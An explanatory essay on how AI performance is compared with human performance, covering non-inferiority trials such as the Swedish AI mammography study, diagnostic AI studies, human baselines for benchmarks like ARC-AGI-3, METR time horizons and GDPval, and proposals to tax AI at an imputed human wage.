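### How much worse is acceptable?

A hospital may want an AI because it saves work, even if it finds no more disease. The trial then only has to show that care with the AI isn't much worse. Researchers do this with a non-inferiority test, setting a margin before the trial for the largest worsening they would accept. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in results stays within that margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since a tiny trial would rarely find one even if it existed.

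Suppose the outcome is missed cancers and the margin is 20%, so the upper end of the interval has to be below a ratio of 1.20. Here are three invented trials, each with two groups of equal size, using the formula from the first section:

| Missed with AI | Missed without AI | Ratio | 95% interval | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.54 to 1.86 | Not shown |
| 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.17 | Yes |
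| 2,200 | 2,000 | 1.10 | 1.04 to 1.17 | Yes |

The small trial fails to show non-inferiority, even though the groups did equally well, because it can't rule out a large difference. The AI passes in the largest trial even though it almost certainly misses more cancers. "Non-inferior" means "not worse by more than we agreed to accept", and statistics can't determine how many more missed cancers we should accept in exchange for the saved labour.

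Small losses can also add up. If a hospital replaced its system three times, and each new one missed 10% more cancers than the last, the final system would miss 33% more than the original radiologists did. The same can happen when regulators approve a device by comparing it with an earlier one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas for them.

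A radiologist looked at every image in both groups. The trial tested a way of allocating radiologists' time, and didn't measure whether software reads mammograms better than a person.

These are the main results, with the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
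| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

An interim analysis had already found that the AI reduced the radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These matter because they are often more advanced. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set a margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, so the AI narrowly passed. That margin would have allowed about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

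The trial found 12% fewer later diagnoses with AI, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the reduction, because its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly describes the reduction as not significant, but the ecancer article, which reproduces the journal's press release, says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%.

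The evidence for better sensitivity is stronger, but the figures are hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers found at screening or in the following two years that were found at screening. The total was 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although two large, randomly assigned groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Chance could explain part of the gap. The AI may also have found slow-growing cancers that would have appeared later, which could help those women. Or it may have found some that would never have caused trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis.

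If all 65 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, the AI group's real sensitivity would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and about half the improvement would disappear. That is probably too pessimistic, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for abnormal cells that hadn't spread into nearby tissue, which are a common source of overdiagnosis. The next round of screening should provide better evidence. If the AI found real cancers early, the women in its group should have fewer left to find.

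The trial is good evidence that Swedish clinics can save radiologists a great deal of time without missing many more cancers, and they will probably miss fewer. It doesn't show whether fewer women die, or whether radiologists lose skill after years of working with the AI. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced.

### Where one radiologist reads each image

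In the United States and South Korea, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The Swedish workload result doesn't apply to such countries, because most of the saving came from dropping the second reading. Cutting two readings per woman by 44% leaves slightly more than one, so a country that already uses one reader would do slightly more reading under the Swedish system.

The result for cancers might carry over better to screening by a single radiologist. An arrangement that misses no more cancers than two radiologists should do at least as well as one, if the radiologists and the women are similar to those in the trial. But the trial didn't measure how much better it would do, because it had no group with a single unaided radiologist.

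Applying results from hospitals that use one radiologist to clinics that use two is riskier. Suppose one radiologist finds 70 of every 100 cancers, two find 78, and one radiologist with an AI finds 75. A company could truthfully tell American hospitals, which use one radiologist, that its product finds more cancers. A Swedish clinic that replaced its second radiologist with the product would miss three more cancers in every 100.

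*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, that compared single readers with and without AI. The readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and didn't recall significantly more women with it. The women weren't randomly assigned, but a single reader without AI is the right comparator for a country where one reader checks each mammogram.

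In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). If the same counts had come from separate groups of women, the interval would have been 0.88 to 1.24. It is narrower here because the two methods found mostly the same cancers, and only their disagreements add uncertainty. The AI alone was also non-inferior to two radiologists, finding 0.98 times as many cancers. But every woman benefited from all the readings, so the study couldn't show which method would have left fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

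*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines the two Swedish studies with the Korean one and gets a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions. This is good advice, since an average of comparisons with one reader and comparisons with two doesn't describe a choice any real clinic faces.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

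A weak comparator can make an AI's advantage look much larger. In 2025, Microsoft AI announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's researchers ran the test. They used 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI began with a summary of two or three sentences, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the case file supplied the answers. Another model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one that treatment would hardly change.

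The doctors diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. The most accurate version of the AI system got 85.5%, and a cheaper version got about 80% while spending less on tests than the doctors did.

The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all of them were generalists, and many of the cases needed a specialist. Nori and colleagues also told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. This was reasonable because the cases and their answers are on the internet, but it means the 19.9% measures what a generalist can work out from memory in about 12 minutes. In practice, the same doctor could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient.

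The AI didn't work under similar restrictions. It simulated a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. The most accurate version ran several panels and combined their conclusions. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team. A team is the better comparison for these cases, because a hospital wouldn't leave them to one generalist.

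The "four times" figure depends heavily on the low human score. Compared with the best of the 21 doctors, who got 41%, the multiple would be about two. Specialists with their usual resources might have reduced it further, though nobody tested them. Microsoft could have given the doctors an offline medical library, or a search engine that blocked the journal, without giving away the answers.

An 80% score on cases this hard is impressive regardless of how the doctors scored. It is weaker evidence of how the AI would perform in an ordinary clinic, because none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. The study therefore couldn't measure how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

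### Doctors with their usual resources

In April 2026 OpenAI published a comparison in which doctors had much better conditions. They answered questions in their own specialty, with web access and as much time as they wanted, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool*. The test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases, and doctors wrote the marking scheme for each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores as 43.7 for the doctors and 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

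The same model outside the product scored 48.1, only 4.4 points above the doctors. Most of the lead therefore depended on the product, which can search medical literature, or on how well it suited the test. OpenAI made both the product and the test, which is a reason for caution. But about a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the AI.

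Other researchers have used real patients' records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave notes from a Boston emergency department to OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors. Two other doctors marked the diagnoses and usually couldn't tell which came from the AI. The version that *Science* published in 2026 included 76 cases, according to epocrates' summary. Using only what was known when the patient arrived, the model gave the right or nearly the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors.

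This is a fairer comparison than Microsoft's because emergency doctors have to act on incomplete notes, though they can also see the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, points out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and they can sometimes do that well without knowing the diagnosis.

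In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had Google's AMIE system interview 100 real patients before their appointments. ReachMD reports that AMIE's diagnoses were about as good as the primary care doctors', but that the doctors' plans were more practical. The doctors were not an independent baseline, because they found AMIE's output useful in preparing for the visits and it may have improved their performance. Google has since planned a larger test, which Google Research describes in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

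Even when doctors work under the same conditions, the choice of doctors matters. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a company's diagnostic system, Doctorina, with eight Polish doctors on 150 invented cases. Most of the researchers worked for the company. Doctorina chose the intended diagnosis in 82% of cases and the doctors in 57%. Its lead over individual doctors ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. With only eight doctors, replacing two or three could have changed the overall lead of 25 points considerably.

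*Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes a review of 83 studies that found almost no difference in accuracy between AI models and non-expert doctors, but expert doctors were about 16 percentage points more accurate than the models. Many of those models are now obsolete, so the gap with experts may have closed.

### When the AI does better than the person using it

When an AI is more accurate than doctors, doctors who use it often remain noticeably less accurate than the AI.

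*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone did much better than either group. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial with 70 clinicians, got a better result by having the clinician and the AI form separate opinions, after which the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The table also includes an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, using figures that Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues report.

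| Task | Usual resources | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five cases | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

In the last row, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. Neither the difference between the two orders nor the gap between the clinicians and the AI alone was statistically significant.

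How a model's advice is presented seems to matter in radiology too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than doctors without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall.

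Patients have more trouble than doctors. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

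When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did worse than the control group at this, and no better at choosing what to do.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Even when a model did suggest the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and a person without medical training had little basis for choosing between them.

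Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The three models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a developer would have to test them with real people to show that.

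So which comparison should decide whether to deploy a medical AI? It should match the choice that the hospital or patient actually faces:

| Decision | Test | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Give doctors an AI assistant | Doctors using the AI | Similar doctors with their usual resources |
| Replace a second radiologist | One radiologist with the AI | Two radiologists |
| Let an AI handle some patients alone | The AI collecting its own information from patients | The care those patients get now |
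| Offer a chatbot to people at home | Ordinary people using the chatbot | What they would otherwise do |

The table doesn't include the score of an AI working alone on written cases, but that score is still useful because it shows how much users might gain from working with the AI in a better way. If the AI alone gets 92% and users working with it get 76%, a hospital has reason to redesign the process, train the users or consider letting the AI do more by itself. But in a written case, someone has already examined the patient and selected the facts, so the 92% doesn't show what would happen if the hospital removed the doctor.

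### When doctors write the answers

All these scores depend on someone knowing the right answer, and that person is often a doctor. Suppose a panel of doctors labels 100 scans and gets ten wrong. A perfect AI would disagree with the panel on those ten and score 90%, while a doctor who made the same ten mistakes would score 100%. No AI can outscore the panel on a test like this, and an AI that is more accurate than the panel can score lower than an ordinary doctor.

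An AI can still beat a doctor when tested against doctors' labels. A panel working carefully may know better than one person working alone, which is how the AI could beat individual doctors on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that physicians help define what "good" looks like in its health tests. Such a test can show that an AI meets those physicians' description of a good answer more fully than another doctor does, but the AI would lose points for being right where those physicians were wrong.

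Doctorina and the four other AI models all missed the intended diagnosis in eight of the Polish study's cases, and every doctor also missed it in seven of those eight. These cases may have been very hard, or the intended diagnosis may have fit the symptoms poorly, but the scores would be the same either way.

One remedy is to use the patient's outcome as the correct answer. The Swedish mammography trial counted confirmed cancers, including those that appeared later, so a radiologist's opinion of the image didn't settle whether a woman had cancer. Human decisions still had some effect on the count, because doctors are more likely to find a slow-growing cancer early if somebody recalls the woman for tests.

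Research on knee pain shows that doctors' labels can hide differences between patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than other patients, even when doctors give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Alternatively, the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may overlook something in the knee.

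In 2021 a team of American researchers tested this with X-rays from 4,172 patients. They trained an AI to predict how much pain each patient reported, instead of training it to reproduce the doctors' grades. On X-rays from patients it hadn't seen, they then measured how much of the racial difference in pain each method could account for:

| Adjusting for | Remaining difference in pain score | Share accounted for |
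|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | – |
| Doctors' grades | 9.7 points | 9% |
| The AI's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

An AI that had learned the doctors' grades perfectly would also have accounted for only 9% and overlooked the same problem. The choice of patients mattered too, because the AI's advantage over the grades shrank by about half when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data.

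The grades can affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. A simulation used the AI's measure instead and kept the total number of knees with severe disease the same. The share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11% to 22%.

Reported pain is also an imperfect standard. It depends on more than the knee, and the AI explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the doctors' grades. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the X-rays the AI was using, or whether surgery would help the additional patients. Finding out whether it would help requires a trial that follows them after treatment. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) have since studied the subject in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, using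 health records and unsupervised clustering, which groups similar patients without doctors labeling them first.

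## How is human performance measured for general-purpose AI models?

A medical trial can compare an AI with the care patients already get. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude have no single job, so there is usually no existing record of human work to compare them with. Evaluators write a test, called a benchmark, and then have to pay people to take it to measure human performance.

### Hiring people to take a test

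The nonprofit ARC Prize measured human performance on a large scale for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions. According to its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. Each got about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had never seen the games and had one attempt at each. People and AI models received the same information at the start, and ARC Prize didn't tell either group whose test it was.

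Each of these choices can change the human score. The $5 bonus gives people a reason not to quit when they get stuck. Because they get only one attempt, the score reflects how well they learn a new game rather than how well they play it after practice. The participants varied in age, income and education, but they weren't a random sample of people, since they all came to a paid session in San Francisco.

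Evaluators also have to score people the way they score the model. If a developer reports the model's average over several attempts but the best result from a group of people, the comparison favours the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks developers to justify using a different summary statistic for people than for the model, and to report any other differences between the two tests.

The spread of human scores and the number of people tested matter as well as the average. Suppose a model scores 85% and five people average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the human average runs from about 68% to 92%, so the model may be worse than people like these. With 50 people and the same spread, the interval is 77% to 83%, and the model's lead is much more convincing.

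Most benchmarks come with far less information than ARC Prize provided. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on tests of models that handle both images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. One stated a time limit for the human participants, and one stated their screen resolution. Without these details, readers can't tell whether people scored low because the questions were hard or because they were rushed.

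*Position*, a machine-learning conference paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), presents a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on measurement research. The researchers applied it to 115 existing baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often describe models as "super-human".

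A poor baseline can overstate or understate human performance, so its flaws don't show that the models are worse than people. Some models now outscore people by so much that a better baseline wouldn't change the result.

Trials that measure uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI need similar care with their control groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines, including keeping the same model version throughout, checking whether people in the control group are secretly using AI, and defining the people to whom the results apply. For new causal claims, the guidelines set a statistical significance threshold of 0.005, stricter than the usual 0.05. Kelly and colleagues also note that AI companies often refer to expert-level work in their capability thresholds without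 specifying whether the expert has access to AI.

### Average people, experts and the best of several

In this invented example, a model answers 70% of a test's questions correctly. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, average 55%, and experts in the subject average 75%. The last two rows show the results of combining five experts' answers, assuming their mistakes are independent and every question has two possible answers.

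| Human baseline | Human score | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average crowd worker | 55% | 15 points above |
| Average expert | 75% | 5 points below |
| Majority vote of five experts | 90% | 20 points below |
| At least one of five experts is right | 99.9% | 30 points below |

The last row is the most misleading, because a real team of five would have to know which member was right. If each person has a chance p of answering correctly, the chance that at least one of k people does is

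1 − (1 − p)^k.

This gets close to 100% for almost any group that is large enough. Even five of the crowd workers would reach 98%.

Something similar has happened with ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from ARC Prize. Its leaderboard lists people at 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark's own technical paper implies a figure of about 53%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That score is slightly below the human baseline if the baseline is 100%, but far above it if the baseline is about 53%.

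### Measuring tasks in human hours

A percentage score on a test is hard to interpret without seeing the questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure does not include the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

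To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. They typically make about four attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks.

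METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. Suppose three engineers finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth gives up after three hours. METR leaves out the fourth engineer's time, so the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

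The model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. α is higher for a more capable model, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be only 26 minutes, so the 128-minute figure is of little use to an employer who needs dependable work.

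A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Whose hours?

Timing slower people makes an AI model look more capable. If the people METR timed had been half as fast, every task would be recorded as twice as long, and every model's time horizon would double. METR says its contractors are like new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project they are working on. An experienced employee might finish one of its two-hour tasks much sooner.

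*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimated how much errors in the human completion times would affect METR's time horizons. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

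The growth rate is much more reliable. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This is because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are the horizons of old and new models, and the ratio between them stays the same. But this doesn't hold if METR had stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether it did.

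Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people. It hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore make the tenfold increase from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small improvement, but needs a much larger improvement to make the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters more for the early history of the trend than for current models, whose horizons are well beyond 30 minutes.

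METR's latest paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had previously warned that its older tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

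The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Measuring how long people take will get harder as tasks get longer. Having four people attempt one 27-hour task would take 108 hours of skilled labour, and some of them would probably fail. Evaluators will have to rely more on estimated times, which could make the measurements less accurate when models start completing the long tasks that matter most.

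The horizons also vary with the type of work. METR's follow-up research found similar growth in other fields, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger criticism using data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's.

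Those benchmark-based figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so Naam's ratios may be too high. But METR itself would expect some gap. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas a real request may be vague, depend on last week's meeting or turn out to be impossible. A 27-hour horizon is good evidence that models can do long, well-defined technical tasks, but it doesn't show that they can do three days of an employee's ordinary work.

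### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3 uses effort as its yardstick instead of time. An action is anything that changes the state of the game, such as a move, and thinking doesn't count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each level that the AI completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, because the ratio is squared to penalize inefficiency more heavily. The maximum score for a level is 115%, so an excellent result on one level can do little to offset poor results on others. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. The final score is the average over all the games.

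Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. The AI takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels, 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 = 32%.

It completed four levels out of five, so someone who read the 32% as a completion rate would badly underestimate it.

The human baseline was originally the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. ARC Prize found that this rewarded luck, because one early guess could decide whether a player matched the record. It switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 1 to 1.15. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

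The term "median player" still suggests someone more ordinary than the baseline reflects, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level, and many didn't. Across the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In one game, only two of 14 players reached the end, so the baseline for its final level comes from those two.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. It also removed or revised games that proved too difficult for people. This is reasonable for a test meant to find things that people can do and AI can't, but the 100% is partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the games. An AI that matches the baseline on every level does better than most of the people who took part.

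AI models have caught up quickly. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. The difference of about 30 points between Astra's scores shows that the software around a model can matter as much as which people it is compared with.

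Even equal scores may reflect different abilities. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes an experiment with simpler puzzles in the style of the first ARC test. Mitchell's group asked people and AI models to explain the rule they had used. When people got a puzzle right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models, including OpenAI's o3, did so about 70% of the time, and their other explanations were wrong or relied on an unintended pattern.

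In another experiment, Mitchell and a colleague changed the order of the alphabet in a set of letter puzzles. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models they tested did substantially worse. So a score on the original puzzles was a fair guide to how a person would handle a new version, but not to how a model would. Those models are now old, but evaluators can use the same method on newer ones by changing a test in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands it.

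### Comparing AI with paid work

Some benchmarks use tasks that people have earned money from, or would normally expect to. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, contains 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. Some of the jobs involve writing code, which the benchmark tests automatically. In others, the model acts as a manager choosing between freelancers' proposals, and it gets credit for making the same choice as the real manager. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned about $400,000.

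The implied human baseline is the full $1 million, since each job was completed by someone. But no single freelancer did them all, and the benchmark leaves out those who tried and failed. This is another best-of-several comparison, but it draws on a whole marketplace instead of five experts.

OpenAI found that a job's price had little relation to whether a model could do it. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or tedious, or because it requires knowledge of an obscure system, and only some of these make the job harder for a model.

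The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, covers a wider range of freelance work, including design, architecture, video and data analysis. It has 240 projects that, on average, took people 29 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is better evidence of the test's difficulty than of what AI can do now.

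OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which are based on their own work and take about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, when graders rated its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

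These percentages count ties as well as wins, so an AI can score above 50% without doing better than the expert. If the AI wins 40% of comparisons, loses 40% and ties 20%, for example, the two are equally good but each scores 60%. This matters less for a score of 83%, because the expert won only 17% of the comparisons.

Employers still need the experts, partly because a job involves more than a GDPval task, which comes with its instructions and files ready and requires only one piece of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capability. One institute's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they include the context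 that a benchmark usually removes.

Price comparisons also tend to leave out the cost of checking. Suppose a freelancer charges $400 for a job, and an AI attempts it for $4. Someone has to check the result, which takes an hour and a half at $60 an hour, or $90. If the AI's work is unusable, the client pays the freelancer after all. The expected cost of trying the AI first is

$4 + $90 + (1 − p) × $400,

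where p is the chance that the AI succeeds.

| AI's chance of success | Expected cost | Compared with $400 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $414 | 4% more |
| 60% | $254 | 37% less |
| 90% | $134 | 67% less |

The client never gets the 99% saving that comparing $4 with $400 suggests. At a 20% success rate, trying the AI first costs more than hiring the freelancer straight away. The figures in the table are right only if the checker notices every bad result. Checking is hardest when the AI's work looks professional and the error is hidden in a spreadsheet formula. A missed error can cost far more than the job was worth.

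The $400 also buys someone who is responsible for the result. A freelancer who delivers something broken may have to fix it for free, refund the client or live with a bad review, and an accountant or engineer can lose a licence. When a client uses an AI instead, most of that risk passes to the client. Using $400 as the value of the AI's work, or as an imputed wage for it, therefore counts a guarantee that the AI didn't provide.

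## How would a tax be computed from the wage a human would have earned?

In *Taxing Robots?* (2017), Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, proposed that a company using robots or AI in place of people pay income tax on the salary a human would have received for equivalent work. The company might also owe social security contributions on that amount. A tax authority would need an exact figure, because the company would owe money on it and could dispute it in court, whereas a rough figure is enough for a client who uses a freelancer's fee to value an AI's work.

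Oberson described a simpler version of the tax in *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (OECD, 2017). The company would pay a lump sum that roughly reflected its ability to pay. Nobody would have to find a comparable human, but a single lump sum would be the same for software that replaces one clerk as for software that replaces fifty.

### Why tax a wage that nobody earned?

Governments get much of their money from taxing work. Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion for the US government in 2025, more than half its revenue (Angelo 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites an official estimate that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. If machines take over paid work,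 revenue from taxing wages could fall just as more people need benefits. Oberson adds that people without wages spend less.

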